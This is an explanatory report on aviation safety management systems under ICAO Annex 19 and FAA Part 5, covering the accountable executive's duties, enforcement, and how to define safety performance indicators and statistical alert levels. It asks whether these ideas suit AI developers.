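# Accountable Executives and Safety Performance Indicators in Aviation, and Whether They Suit AI Developers

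## What is an aviation safety management system, and who must have one?

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's formal system for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking that the controls work and communicating about safety. Many countries legally require airlines, airports, air traffic services and aircraft manufacturers to have one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sets the international standards in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the main rules, which are in Title 14, Part 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations ("Part 5").

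Two parts of an SMS might interest other industries, including the companies that train the most capable AI models. One named person, the accountable executive, answers for the SMS, and the organisation measures its safety performance and reviews the results. Both parts depend on a larger routine for dealing with hazards.

### Why regulators added it to the older rules

Most older aviation rules followed accidents. Investigators worked out why an aircraft had crashed, and the regulator then changed a design requirement or an operating rule to prevent similar crashes. In its 2024 rule, *Safety Management Systems*, the FAA describes that approach as reactive and asks companies to look for hazards before anyone gets hurt. It argues that companies are best placed to do this because they are closest to the hazards and know most about their own operations and products. Commercial accidents have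 also become rarer over the last few decades, which leaves a regulator that waits for crashes with less to learn from.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, also called for SMS. It first recommended SMS in 1997, mainly for shipping. Its investigators kept finding that the way organisations worked had helped cause accidents, and between 2007 and 2021 the board made 18 recommendations about SMS for aviation organisations.

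The older safety regulations still apply alongside the SMS requirements. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), which contains the latest changes to the annex, describes compliance with those regulations as the foundation of an organisation's SMS. An airline must still carry out a mandatory inspection, for example, even if its own risk assessment finds little risk.

A hazard is a condition or an object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident or incident. Risk combines the severity and likelihood of a hazard's potential effect. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an event could have occurred, such as the number of flights or flight hours. Lagging indicators count harm that has already occurred, such as passenger injuries. Leading indicators track conditions or activities that people expect to come before harm, such as overdue repairs.

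The word "foreseeably" in the definition of a hazard comes from Part 5, the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2025). ICAO's definition has no such limit and covers anything "with the potential to cause or contribute to" an accident or incident. The FAA proposed adopting the wording about potential when it revised Part 5, but kept its own. The difference probably matters little for a worn tyre, but it could matter more for a new technology, where people may disagree about what was foreseeable.

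### One hazard through the four components

Annex 19 and Part 5 divide an SMS into the same four components: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. To see how they fit together, suppose an airport repaints a taxiway and leaves an old line faintly visible near the point where aircraft must stop before entering a runway. In rain the two lines look alike, and a tired crew could roll past the real one.

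Part 5 requires an airline to have a written safety policy that sets its safety objectives, commits the necessary resources, tells employees what they must report and defines unacceptable behaviour. The accountable executive signs it. The airline must also decide which levels of management may accept a safety risk on its behalf. These requirements affect what a captain does after she has rolled a few metres past the stopping point and nobody else has seen it. She is more likely to report it if she knows that the company wants the report and that she will not lose her job over an honest mistake. Suppose she reports it through the confidential system that Part 5 requires the airline to provide, and a week later another crew reports the same thing.

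The airline now has to apply safety risk management. Its staff first describe the setting of the hazard, including crew procedures, the weather and lighting, the people and equipment involved, and where the airline depends on others. They then estimate the risk. An aircraft that strays onto an active runway could collide with another at high speed, so the severity is extreme even if the likelihood is low. If the risk is more than the airline has decided to accept, its staff must design a control, such as a procedure telling crews to stop short of the first line they see and confirm their position with the control tower. Before introducing the procedure, they must judge whether it would make the risk acceptable.

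However, an airline cannot repaint an airport's taxiway. Since the 2024 revision, an organisation that finds a hazard in its operating environment must notify any other organisation that contributes to the safety of its services and could fix the problem. Here that means the airport, and the busier US airports must have their own SMS under a separate 2023 FAA rule. In a similar FAA example from manufacturing, pilots report small, repeated problems with the flight controls, and their airline passes the reports to the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces the fault, which no single pilot or airline could have done, to a badly calibrated tool on the assembly line. It then corrects the calibration and works out which aircraft already in service might have the same defect.

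Safety assurance means finding out whether the control works. The airline has to monitor and audit its operations, investigate incidents and analyse what its employees report. It might count how often crews still pass the stopping point per thousand departures from that airport. An auditor might sit in the cockpit and watch whether crews stop and call the tower. If crews keep passing the stopping point, the control is ineffective, and staff must take the hazard back through risk management. They must do the same if they find a new hazard, such as the extra calls crowding the radio frequency at busy times.

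Safety promotion covers training and communication. The airline tells its pilots about the confusing line, trains them in the new procedure and explains why it exists. Part 5 specifically requires the explanation, which matters because a crew that does not know the reason for an extra stop may well skip it when the flight is late. The pilots who reported the line also learn that somebody acted on their reports.

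The components do not always run in sequence. Part 5 places the confidential reporting system under safety assurance, so in this example the airline first learned of the hazard through assurance and later used assurance to check the remedy. The airline must also keep risk management records for as long as the control remains relevant, and assurance records for at least five years.

Part 5 requires an SMS appropriate to the organisation's size, scope and complexity. For example, an operator whose only pilot does all the safety-related work need not set up a confidential reporting system, because the pilot would have nobody to report to. The rule covers only activities that directly affect aviation safety, so it does not apply to functions such as payroll.

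### What Annex 19 requires, and of whom

ICAO regulates airlines and manufacturers indirectly, through standards that bind states. Each state must require the organisations under its authority to have an SMS, normally by writing the standard into national law. A state that does not do so, or does it differently, must notify ICAO of the difference under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, even if its own rule is stricter. ICAO describes its standards as having "a conditional binding force" because they bind a state to the extent that it has not notified a difference. States undertake only to try to follow ICAO's Recommended Practices, and need not report on them.

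A particular company's obligations therefore depend on national law and how the regulator enforces it, and cannot be determined from the text of Annex 19 alone. The list of notified differences is an imperfect guide, because ICAO's governing bodies have repeatedly found that the notices are not timely or current enough. ICAO also gets information from its regular audits of member states' safety oversight, which began in 1999.

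Some safety management requirements date back to November 2001, according to ICAO, but they were scattered across annexes on other subjects. ICAO's Council, its governing body of 36 states, adopted the first edition of Annex 19 in February 2013 to bring them together, and it became applicable on 14 November 2013. The second edition followed in 2016 and became applicable on 7 November 2019. The Council adopted Amendment 2 on 23 June 2025. It becomes applicable on 26 November 2026, and states have until 26 October 2026 to notify ICAO of any differences between their own rules and the amended annex. Among other things, the amendment revises the provisions on safety performance indicators and targets.

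Annex 19 covers most of the organisations on which an international flight depends:

- airlines and helicopter operators that fly international commercial services, and the approved maintenance organisations that serve them
- training organisations whose work exposes them to the risks of operating aircraft
- air traffic services and certified airports
- organisations that design or manufacture aircraft, engines or propellers

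Amendment 2 extends the SMS requirement to certified heliports, operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally, and the maintenance organisations that serve those operators. It also recommends that states periodically consider whether other sectors should have an SMS, and ICAO mentions ground handling as a candidate. Private operators of large or turbojet aeroplanes on international flights are subject to lighter rules, under which the state that registers the aircraft sets the criteria.

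Designers and manufacturers are the most useful group to compare with AI developers. An airline can watch its own flights, but a manufacturer's mistakes may only show up years later in aircraft that other companies operate. The first edition of Annex 19 applied the SMS framework to the design and manufacture of aircraft, and the second extended it to engines and propellers. The European Union's SMS rules for design and production organisations have applied since March 2023.

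### Part 5 in the United States

The United States began with its large airlines. In 2010, Congress directed the FAA to require them to have an SMS, and the agency published Part 5 in January 2015. By 2018, all of them had an SMS that the FAA found acceptable.

The FAA then widened the rule. The new version appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 April and took effect on 28 May. It added charter, commuter and commercial air tour operators, companies that hold FAA approval for both the design and the production of the same product, and companies that license their approved design to another firm for production. A law passed in December 2020, after the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, required the FAA to cover companies with both approvals, and the agency chose to add the other groups itself.

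The FAA based its case for requiring an SMS at charter and commuter operators partly on their accident record. They had 215 accidents between 2015 and 2019, in which 121 people died. The FAA identified 35 accidents with deaths or serious injuries that an SMS could have mitigated. Officials made that judgement after the event, so the figure is not a measured effect.

| Organisation | Already approved when the 2024 rule took effect | New applicants |
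|---|---|---|
| Large airlines | Existing SMS to meet the revised rule by 28 May 2025 | SMS required, no transition period |
| Charter and commuter operators, air tours | SMS and declaration of compliance by 28 May 2027 | SMS required, no transition period |
| Manufacturers with design and production approval, and designers that license production | Plan by 28 November 2024, working SMS by 28 May 2027 | Working SMS within 36 months of submitting a plan |

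The FAA checks these groups in different ways. A charter operator declares its own compliance. The FAA does not have to accept the SMS beforehand, but it can ask for evidence at any time. A manufacturer must submit its implementation plan for the FAA to approve. A manufacturer that holds both approvals must also send the FAA a summary of its confidential employee reports every six months.

Unlike Annex 19, Part 5 still does not cover independent repair stations, training organisations or air traffic services, and it leaves airports to the separate 2023 rule. Some organisations outside Part 5 have joined a voluntary FAA programme. As of October 2023, its members included 24 repair stations, two pilot schools and one training centre.

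As of early September 2026, charter and air tour operators still had until 28 May 2027 to file their declarations with a local FAA office, according to FAA guidance. *Not Just a Date on the Calendar* (Rodrigues, 2026), an opinion piece for the Flight Safety Foundation, estimates that the deadline affects roughly 1,848 charter and commuter operators and several hundred air tour operators, most of which have never built a formal SMS.

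Many operators may be leaving themselves little time to meet the deadline. Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (August 2026) reports that most operators had not yet said they would meet the requirement. This is weak evidence, because even operators making good progress don't have to declare anything before the deadline. A trade survey is slightly better evidence. AVweb's *VAI Survey Highlights Gaps In Readiness For 2027 SMS Mandate* reports that more than a quarter of the helicopter and other vertical-flight operators who responded were either unprepared or only starting. Smaller operators often cited limited resources and uncertainty about what steps to take, and some were relying on outside consultants.

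## Who is the accountable executive, and what must that person do?

Part 5 does not tie the role of accountable executive to a job title. Under section 5.25 of the FAA rule, an organisation must identify somebody who passes four tests, whatever else that person does in the company. The accountable executive:

- has final authority over the operations that the organisation's certificate allows
- controls the money those operations need
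- controls the staff they need
- keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety performance

At an ordinary airline, probably only the chief executive or president meets the tests. A head of safety would not, because she does not decide how many mechanics the airline hires, and neither would a finance director, who controls money but does not run flight operations. The tests concern only the operations under the certificate, so a group with several businesses could probably name the head of its aviation business. That becomes doubtful if a parent company sets the aviation budget each year, and Part 5 does not explain how much control is enough.

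The executive also has five duties. The first is to make sure that the organisation implements its SMS properly and that the system works in every relevant area. The next three concern the safety policy, which the executive must develop and sign, communicate throughout the organisation, and review regularly. The fifth is to review safety performance regularly and direct the action needed to correct substandard results. Reviewing results probably matters most, because it informs the person who can pay to fix the problems.

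Part 5 sets no interval for these reviews. When an engineering school at the University of Southern California suggested annual reviews of the safety policy, the FAA replied in 2024 that each organisation should choose an interval that suits it. Part 5 does not define "substandard" either. Organisations measure safety performance against their own safety objectives, so a company with modest objectives may have little to correct.

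### Accountability and responsibility

Annex 19 is less demanding about who the executive is. Element 1.2 of its Appendix 2 requires an organisation to identify an accountable executive who is responsible on its behalf for implementing and maintaining an effective SMS. It does not mention final authority, money or staff. Under that wording, a company could name someone who needed a colleague to approve the budget, unless national law prevented it. The National Business Aviation Association, a US trade body, complained that the American requirement was less flexible than ICAO's. The FAA replied that states may write their own rules as long as they include every element of ICAO's framework.

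ICAO also distinguishes accountability, an obligation that nobody may delegate, from responsibilities, which are functions and activities that people may delegate. The accountable executive is accountable for implementing and maintaining the SMS, while a safety manager is responsible for the same work. The manager might assign an analyst to read pilots' reports. If the analyst misses a pattern, the executive still has to answer for the failure. The distinction appears only in an explanatory note, and ICAO does not treat its notes as part of the binding standards.

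Part 5 does not define "responsibility" or "accountability". It gives the executive "ultimate responsibility" where ICAO would write "accountability", but the effect is similar because the executive keeps that responsibility after delegating the work. The FAA allows a company to hire a contractor to run parts of its SMS, but not to take on the executive's role.

Europe uses the title "accountable manager". Under the European Union's air operations regulation, No 965/2012, an airline must appoint a manager with the authority to ensure that its activities can be financed and carried out in line with the rules. This resembles the FAA's requirements on money and authority, although the regulation does not separately require control of staff. Under European guidance for maintenance organisations, the accountable manager should normally be the chief executive, but can be someone else who has direct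 access to the chief executive and enough funding for maintenance.

### The people who report to the executive

The executive cannot read every report or check every repair. Part 5 requires the executive to designate enough managers to coordinate the SMS, help identify hazards, monitor whether controls work and promote safety. These managers must report regularly to the executive on how the SMS is performing and what needs improvement. Other managers are accountable for hazards and controls within their areas.

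The FAA originally proposed a single management representative for this work. Some airlines and trade bodies wanted to organise it themselves, and the agency agreed in *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the rule that created Part 5. It still considered one representative the most direct arrangement, but accepted that the executive might do the work as a side duty at a small airline and that a large one might need a team. Whoever does the work needs enough independence to take a problem directly to the executive.

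Annex 19 requires a safety manager. Several people may share the role, or one person may combine it with other jobs, provided this creates no conflict of interest. For example, a safety manager who also drew up the pilots' rosters would have to judge whether her own rosters left crews too tired to fly.

How this works depends heavily on the airline's size. About 90 airlines held large-airline certificates in early 2012, and a third of them had ten or fewer aeroplanes. According to the FAA, the bigger airlines in its voluntary trial usually had a safety committee in each division, chaired by a senior vice-president and supported by a working group. A corporate committee brought the division heads together with the most senior executives. At a small airline, the director of safety might be the only support staff. Several layers of committees can weaken a warning on its way up, so the direct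 line to the executive matters more at a big airline.

Neither text specifies which levels of management may accept safety risk, so each organisation must decide for itself. An airline might let a station manager accept a risk of minor damage to a baggage cart, but allow only the accountable executive to accept any risk of a fatal accident.

Ordinary employees have a less certain role in these decisions. The Association of Flight Attendants feared that employees would supply reports without a say in what happened next. The FAA replied that their participation was essential, but it let each airline decide whether employees would sit on safety boards or working groups.

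Neither Part 5 nor the SMS framework in Annex 19 gives the board of directors a duty of its own. Annex 19 requires senior management to be directly accountable. Part 5 requires a code of ethics that covers all employees, including managers and officers, but it does not mention directors. This gap matters because a board usually appoints the chief executive, sets his pay and approves the largest spending. Directors have duties under company law, but neither aviation text requires the executive to tell them about a serious hazard or requires them to ask about one.

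### Why one person, and why the one with the budget

Most safety controls require money or staff time. An airline might need extra training, more spare parts or more time between flights for inspections, and a safety manager without a budget can only ask for them. If separate executives controlled flying, money and staff, each could support a control while waiting for another to pay for it. After an accident, it might be hard to tell who had refused. If one named person controls all three, a refusal is easier to trace, and that person has a reason to find out what the safety staff want.

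Parts of the industry resisted this arrangement before the 2015 rule. The Air Transport Association, which represented large airlines, wanted the FAA to stop making the executive responsible for implementing the SMS. It and two other airline associations thought the safety management representative was better suited to the job. The aircraft manufacturer Bombardier worried that the executive could not share tasks with other executives. The manufacturer Cessna and a company called Futron wanted the FAA either to clarify the executive's authority over operations and resources or to remove it. The main pilots' union supported a single accountable executive.

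The FAA kept the requirement for a single accountable executive, arguing that it "ensures that executive management is integrally involved" in overseeing safety performance. It clarified that the executive must be able to direct the airline's activities and allocate resources to make safety controls effective, but need not do all the daily work. The agency was probably right to reject the airlines' proposal to move implementation to a safety representative, who would have lacked the money to do it.

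The question came up again before the 2024 revision, when the Small UAV Coalition, which represents drone companies, asked why one person had to pass all four tests even though a finance chief or head of human resources might oversee some functions better. The FAA pointed to its guidance on choosing an executive but did not directly defend requiring one person to pass them all. The coalition had a point about expertise, but dividing the role would again leave executives waiting for one another.

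A chief executive must fund safety measures but also answers to the owners for profit, and so has a reason to avoid the expense. The code of ethics responds by stating that safety is the organisation's highest priority, and the FAA adds that safety "must not be compromised" when it conflicts with other considerations. But the FAA also accepts that no organisation can eliminate risk, and says the code creates no new standard of care. The code therefore gives an executive little help in deciding whether a small reduction in risk is worth several million dollars. Choosing a different accountable executive would not remove the conflict, since an independent safety chief would still need money from somebody who worried about profit. The conflict is a better argument for an independent check on the executive, perhaps by the board, than for naming somebody else.

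The executive may also lack technical knowledge. Part 5 does not require him to be qualified in engineering or flying, but it does require training in his SMS duties, and the company must keep a record of that training for as long as he works there. The training might teach him to question a risk assessment, but it is unlikely to help him judge whether an engineer has correctly estimated how fast a crack will grow. Under European guidance for maintenance organisations, the accountable manager need not know the technical details. In both systems, the executive depends on good advisers who are willing to tell him unwelcome things.

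The role could also become a formality, with a busy chief executive signing the policy, sitting through a presentation every quarter and leaving everything else to the safety department. Part 5 makes this somewhat harder by requiring the executive to take part in reviews of safety performance and the organisation to keep records of those reviews' outputs. An FAA inspector can check whether a review took place and whether the company acted afterwards, but would find it much harder to tell whether the executive understood the safety indicators or asked a difficult question about them.

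### A request to ground six aircraft

Suppose an airline finds cracks in a bracket that supports a wing flap on two of its aircraft. Mechanics have not yet inspected six others of the same age. The safety manager asks to ground all six for three days for inspection. This would cost the airline $150,000 per aircraft per day, or $2.7 million in total.

If the aircraft remain legally fit to fly and no safety rule requires the inspection before the next flight, the decision is up to the airline, and Part 5 would divide it roughly as follows.

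| Person | What that person may decide |
|---|---|
| Safety manager | May assess the risk and take the request directly to the accountable executive. May ground aircraft only if the airline has given her that power. |
| Vice-president for maintenance | May accept the risk if it falls within the limit that the airline has set for that post. |
| Finance director | May advise on the cost, but cannot overrule the accountable executive. |
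| Accountable executive | May ground the aircraft, or keep them flying if the risk is acceptable under the airline's own process. |
| Board of directors | Has no decision to make under Part 5, but may question or replace the executive. |

The safety manager rates the risk as high, because losing a flap could make an aircraft difficult to control. The vice-president is allowed to accept only moderate risks, so he must pass the request to the accountable executive, who asks for a cheaper option. The engineers suggest inspecting the visible part of each bracket every night until the aircraft reach their next scheduled maintenance.

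Before adopting that plan, the airline must evaluate whether it would make the risk acceptable. Part 5 leaves the airline to define acceptable risk. If a crack could grow unseen behind the bracket, nightly inspections may not meet the airline's definition, and the executive should ground the aircraft or find a better control. If the engineers can show that mechanics would catch a crack in time, he may keep the aircraft flying even though the safety manager still disagrees, because Part 5 does not require him to follow her advice.

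The airline must keep a record of the outcome, but Part 5 does not expressly require it to record the safety manager's disagreement. A careful safety manager would want that disagreement in writing. If the vice-president had exceeded his limit and accepted the risk without telling anyone, the accountable executive would still have ultimate responsibility for the result.

### What happens if the executive fails

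Part 5 contains no penalty clause, so the FAA relies on its general powers. In 2015 the FAA said it would use discretion in enforcing the rule, because every SMS is different and compliance depends on the facts. It also encouraged airlines that discover a violation through their SMS to report it under an existing voluntary disclosure programme. An executive who finds and corrects a problem may therefore face less trouble than one who does not look for problems.

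The FAA's strongest power is that it can amend, suspend or revoke an airline's certificate when safety requires it, under Section 44709 of Title 49 of the US Code. An airline cannot lawfully operate without its certificate, so the threat gives the chief executive a reason to care. But suspending a large airline would strand passengers and harm employees who had done nothing wrong, so the FAA might hesitate to do it over poor management reviews alone.

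Civil penalties are easier to fit to the violation. Section 46301 of the same title makes a person who violates an aviation safety regulation liable to pay them. The FAA's proposed wording for the 2024 rule would have prohibited an airline or charter operator from flying while it did not comply with Part 5. Each flight would then have been a new violation, so violations would have accumulated quickly at an airline with 1,000 flights a day. The FAA removed the wording because it had not intended that result.

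It is less clear whether the FAA could fine the accountable executive personally. Most of Part 5 imposes duties on the organisation, but section 5.25(b) lists things the executive "must accomplish", and the FAA has confirmed that these are the executive's responsibilities, as distinct from the organisation's. Under FAA regulations, a "person" can be an individual or a company. Section 46301 also covers individuals, though generally with lower maximum penalties than for large companies. An executive who never reviewed safety performance might therefore have personally violated the rule.

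The rule also supports a narrower reading, in which the company holds the certificate and section 5.25(b) describes a job that the company must ensure somebody does. When the FAA discussed enforcement in 2015, it addressed airlines and did not mention penalties for executives. A personal civil penalty therefore looks possible but uncertain. Part 5 does not make the executive automatically punishable for an accident, and it gives the FAA no express power to remove an executive who meets the four tests. Criminal law still applies to the executive's own conduct. For example, knowingly filing a false declaration of compliance could be a federal crime.

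In Europe, the personal penalties an accountable manager can face depend largely on national law. The European Union's main aviation safety regulation, No 2018/1139, requires member states to set penalties for violations, and these can differ between countries.

Private lawsuits also put pressure on the executive. The FAA warned in 2015 that the law protecting safety information from release by the agency does not necessarily protect an airline's documents in civil litigation. Lawyers for crash victims might obtain a memo showing that the executive read a warning and refused to pay for the fix. This risk gives the executive a good reason to take written warnings seriously, but it could also tempt him to discourage people from writing them.

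## How are safety indicators defined, built and reviewed?

A safety performance indicator is a metric that an organisation uses to monitor its safety performance, usually a count of events divided by exposure. A target is the value that the indicator should reach within a given period. Not every regulation requires them by name, although descriptions of SMS often present both as compulsory everywhere. Neither term appears in Part 5. The second edition of Annex 19, which applies until 26 November 2026, requires both, but ICAO has relaxed the wording that will replace it.

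### What the rules demand

Part 5 deals with measurement in subpart D, sections 5.71 to 5.75. An organisation must acquire data on its operations, products and services, analyse them, and assess its safety performance against its own safety objectives. The assessments must include reviews by the accountable executive. Their purposes are to:

- make sure that people comply with the organisation's risk controls
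- evaluate how the SMS is performing
- find controls that do not work
- identify changes in the operating environment that might create hazards
- identify new hazards

As in the taxiway example, the organisation must take new hazards and ineffective controls back through risk management. If a control is sound but crews ignore it, the organisation may not need a new risk analysis, but section 5.75 still requires it to correct the deficiency.

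The FAA defines a safety objective as "a measurable goal or desirable outcome related to safety". The "or" means an objective need not contain a number. An airline could aim for fewer dangerous landings and judge its progress partly from audits and interviews with pilots. It would still need data and would probably struggle to convince an inspector without counting something, but Part 5 lets the airline decide what to count.

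Standard 3.1.2 in Appendix 2 of the second edition of Annex 19 requires an organisation to verify its safety performance against its indicators and targets. An airline therefore needs both if its government has copied the standard into law.

Amendment 2 is broader. ICAO will require an organisation to have ways of measuring its safety performance and its progress towards its safety objectives, and of checking that its risk controls work. Indicators and targets appear only in an explanatory note, which refers to guidance on indicators, "qualitative means" and the "appropriate use" of targets. ICAO appears to have deleted the old standard 3.1.2, since the new standard has no paragraph number, which would make little sense if a second paragraph still followed it. If 3.1.2 is gone, Annex 19 will be closer to Part 5, with each organisation measuring itself mainly against its own objectives.

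ICAO made a similar change for states. Each state must have a state safety programme, meaning its laws, policies and activities for managing aviation safety. The second edition requires the state to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" to achieve through that programme. Under Amendment 2, the state must instead establish indicators, supported by qualitative means as needed, and set targets only "where appropriate". ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) gives an assessment of how mature the SMSs are in one part of the industry as an example of a qualitative indicator.

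ICAO says it made the change because states had difficulty establishing an acceptable level. After a recommendation from its Thirteenth Air Navigation Conference, it reviewed all the provisions in Annex 19 on managing safety performance and chose what it calls "more foundational" ones. It gives little detail about the difficulties, but its impact assessment mentions the challenge of "establishing meaningful indicators supported by available data". A state with few flights probably has the most trouble, because it might go a decade without an accident even if its airlines are unsafe. ICAO expects the industry to need two to five years to implement the new provisions on safety performance, and one or two years for most of the other SMS changes.

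The original proposal removed targets from the provisions altogether, according to Chakib's presentation for ICAO, *Annex 19 Amendment 2 Proposals* (2023). Eighty-three states and eight international organisations replied, and the adopted text kept targets for states where appropriate. ICAO does not explain why, but the compromise seems sensible, because a target is useful to an organisation with enough data to know what it can achieve and is otherwise largely a guess.

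| Rule | What it requires | Indicators | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 5 | Organisations assess performance against their own safety objectives | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Annex 19, second edition | Organisations verify performance against indicators and targets | Required | Required |
| Annex 19 with Amendment 2, for organisations | Organisations measure performance and progress towards objectives, and check controls | In a note only | In a note only |
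| Annex 19 with Amendment 2, for states | States measure the performance of their aviation system | Required | Where appropriate |

National regulators can still ask for more. TCAA, the Tanzanian regulator, recommends in its guidance setting both an alert level and a target for each indicator, as applicable. An alert level is a value or pattern that triggers an investigation.

### Building one indicator

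Suppose an airline that flies 5,000 approaches a month wants to reduce the risk of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway. The airline might go years without an excursion. ICAO warns that relying on counts of such rare events can create false confidence, because an organisation with no recent accidents may still be close to having one.

The airline therefore also counts a precursor, the unstable approach. On an unstable approach, the aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or not ready to land, and may touch down too far along the runway to stop in time. ICAO uses the same example, treating excursions per 1,000 landings as a lagging indicator, the percentage of pilots trained in stable approaches as a leading one, and unstable approaches as something in between. An airport worried about bird strikes could similarly count the strikes, bird sightings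 near aircraft, and its own efforts to scare birds away.

ICAO advises choosing the lagging indicator first, so that the other indicators relate to the harm the organisation wants to prevent. It expects many organisations to start with the data they already have, but warns against choosing indicators only because they are easy to measure. Whether fewer unstable approaches lead to fewer accidents is a separate question, and it matters a great deal for AI developers.

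The airline next has to define the event. Suppose it checks every aircraft at 1,000 feet above the runway and counts the approach as unstable if any of the following is true:

- the aircraft is more than 10 knots faster or 5 knots slower than its intended speed
- it is descending at more than 1,000 feet per minute
- its landing gear or flaps are not in the landing position
- it is too far from the correct path to the runway

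These limits are invented for the example, but any real definition would involve similar choices. An aircraft 11 knots too fast counts as much as one 40 knots too fast. An approach that becomes unstable at 600 feet does not count. The airline could add a second check at 500 feet, or separate mild cases from severe ones, but it would then have more numbers to follow.

The airline also needs a measure of exposure, because a busy month would produce more unstable approaches even if pilots flew just as well. ICAO gives an example in which air traffic control records three altitude deviations in July and six in August, when traffic doubled. ICAO concludes that the rate fell. The rate stayed the same, because deviations and traffic both doubled, but the advice to use rates is still right.

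ICAO's example divides unstable approaches by landings. Dividing by approaches is slightly better, because a crew on an unstable approach should often abandon the landing and try again (a go-around), and that approach doesn't end in a landing. The difference is small at most airlines, but an airline should keep the same denominator so that it can compare one year with the next.

According to ICAO, the description of an indicator should cover six things. The airline might fill them in as follows.

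| Item | The airline's choice |
|---|---|
| What the indicator measures | Approaches that fail any of the four tests at 1,000 feet |
| Purpose | To help manage the risk of runway excursions, and to inform the chief pilot and the accountable executive |
| Unit and calculation | Unstable approaches divided by all approaches, times 1,000 |
| People responsible | An analyst collects and checks the data, the safety manager monitors and reports the rate, and the chief pilot acts on it |
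| Source of data | Flight recordings from every aircraft |
| Frequency | Calculated every month and reviewed by the executive every quarter |

Finally, the airline sets a target of lowering its average rate from 14 per 1,000 last year to 12 this year. It should have a reason to think 12 is possible, such as a new simulator session on managing speed during descent. The target serves a different purpose from the alert level. A month at 15 would be worse than the target, but it could easily be ordinary variation and might not justify an investigation.

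### Setting the alert levels

The fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (Doc 9859)*, from 2018, uses the term "safety triggers" for alert levels and recommends them only if practicable. ICAO planned a fifth edition for late 2025, but the manual's web page still listed the fourth in July 2026.

ICAO's *Alert levels calculation*, a short worksheet, bases the alert levels on the previous year's results. It draws three lines on a graph, at one, two and three standard deviations above the previous year's average. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the values spread around their average:

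SD = √(Σ(x − μ)² ÷ N)

Here x is each month's rate, μ is the average and N is the number of months. Last year's rates, in the table below, add up to 168, so their average is 14. The squared differences from that average add up to 48. Dividing 48 by 12 gives 4, and the square root of 4 is 2. The three lines for this year are therefore at 16, 18 and 20 unstable approaches per 1,000.

The worksheet does not explain how many months above a line should count as an alert. A common set of rules, which appears to come from the third edition of ICAO's manual (2013), calls for an investigation after any of these:

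- one month above the line at three standard deviations
- two consecutive months above the line at two standard deviations
- three consecutive months above the line at one standard deviation

| Month | Last year | This year | Alert this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 | 15.2 | |
| February | 17 | 17.0 | |
| March | 14 | 13.4 | |
| April | 12 | 16.8 | |
| May | 11 | 17.4 | |
| June | 13 | 17.2 | Third consecutive month above 16 |
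| July | 14 | 14.6 | |
| August | 11 | 18.6 | |
| September | 13 | 19.2 | Second consecutive month above 18 |
| October | 15 | 15.4 | |
| November | 16 | 20.8 | Above 20 |
| December | 17 | 14.2 | |

February does not cause an alert, because it is a single month above the lowest line. August does not cause one either, although it is worse than any month in spring. The rules detect a moderate increase if it lasts, and a large one immediately.

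Some alerts would happen even if nothing had changed. Suppose the airline's true rate stays at 14 with a standard deviation of 2, and the monthly rates are independent and normally distributed, meaning that they follow a bell curve. The chance that any one month exceeds 16 is then 15.87%. For 18 it is 2.28%, and for 20 it is 0.135%. The chance that each rule causes a false alarm in a given month follows from these figures:

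- one month above 20: 0.135%
- two consecutive months above 18: 0.0228² = 0.05%
- three consecutive months above 16: 0.1587³ = 0.40%

These add up to about 0.59%. Some months would break more than one rule, and counting those months only once lowers the total to 0.57%, or one month in 175. If the airline starts afresh each January, it has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm a year. That is tolerable for one indicator. But an airline with 20 independent indicators would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one false alarm a year, and its staff might start to ignore the alarms.

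The rules can also be slow to trigger an alert. If the true rate rose permanently from 14 to 16, the airline would have 10 more unstable approaches every month. On the same assumptions, the chance of having had an alert would reach 50% after seven or eight months.

The real false-alarm rate is probably higher than calculated. The airline has to estimate its true average and spread from only twelve months of data, which alone raises an ordinary month's chance of crossing the top line from 0.135% to about 0.9%. The months are also unlikely to be independent. Last year's highest rates came in winter, perhaps because of strong winds, so winter months are more likely to cross a line without any new cause. Comparing each month with the same month in earlier years would help, if the airline has enough years of data.

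Another problem is that recalculating the lines every year makes the airline more tolerant after a bad year. This year's average was 16.65, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so next year's lines would rise to about 18.8, 20.9 and 23.0. November's rate, the worst in two years, would then fall below the middle line. It would be safer to keep the old lines until somebody decides that the higher rate is acceptable and records why.

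A more basic problem is that small airlines record too few events for the top line to be a reliable alert. With 500 approaches a month and the same rate, an airline would expect only seven unstable approaches. If these happen independently, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 2.6 events, or 5.3 per 1,000 approaches, which puts the top line close to 30. If the true rate doubled to 28, the monthly rate would still cross that line in fewer than half of all months. Such an airline would learn more by examining each unstable approach than by charting the rate.

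The exact formula for setting alert levels matters less than these problems. Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Manual Advisory (AMA) No. 571.101/1* applies three calculation methods to the same data and gets slightly different alert levels. It says the differences are not significant, and adds that a badly chosen level should be obvious to anyone looking at a good display of the data.

### Where the data come from

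An alert shows that something may have changed but doesn't identify the cause. To find it, the airline needs several kinds of data, and Part 5 sets a minimum. Besides the audits, incident investigations and confidential reports in the taxiway example, the airline must watch for changes in its operating environment, evaluate the SMS itself, and investigate outside warnings and possible breaches of the rules or of its own controls.

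Flight data monitoring is the best source for counting unstable approaches. Airliners record speed, height, flap position and many other readings throughout the flight. The airline copies the recordings and uses software to find flights that exceeded its limits. This method covers almost every flight and does not depend on pilots admitting mistakes. However, the recordings rarely show why a crew was too fast. The pilots may have been tired or distracted, or a controller may have kept them high for too long.

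Pilots can explain this in confidential reports. A captain might write that controllers now change the landing runway at the last minute, which leaves her crew too little time to slow down. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens. If reports of unstable approaches double, pilots may be flying worse, or they may trust the reporting system more. ICAO even gives higher reporting levels as an example of a safety objective. It also warns that a change in working practices can lead to underreporting until staff have accepted it, so a fall in reports just after a change doesn't necessarily mean that safety has improved.

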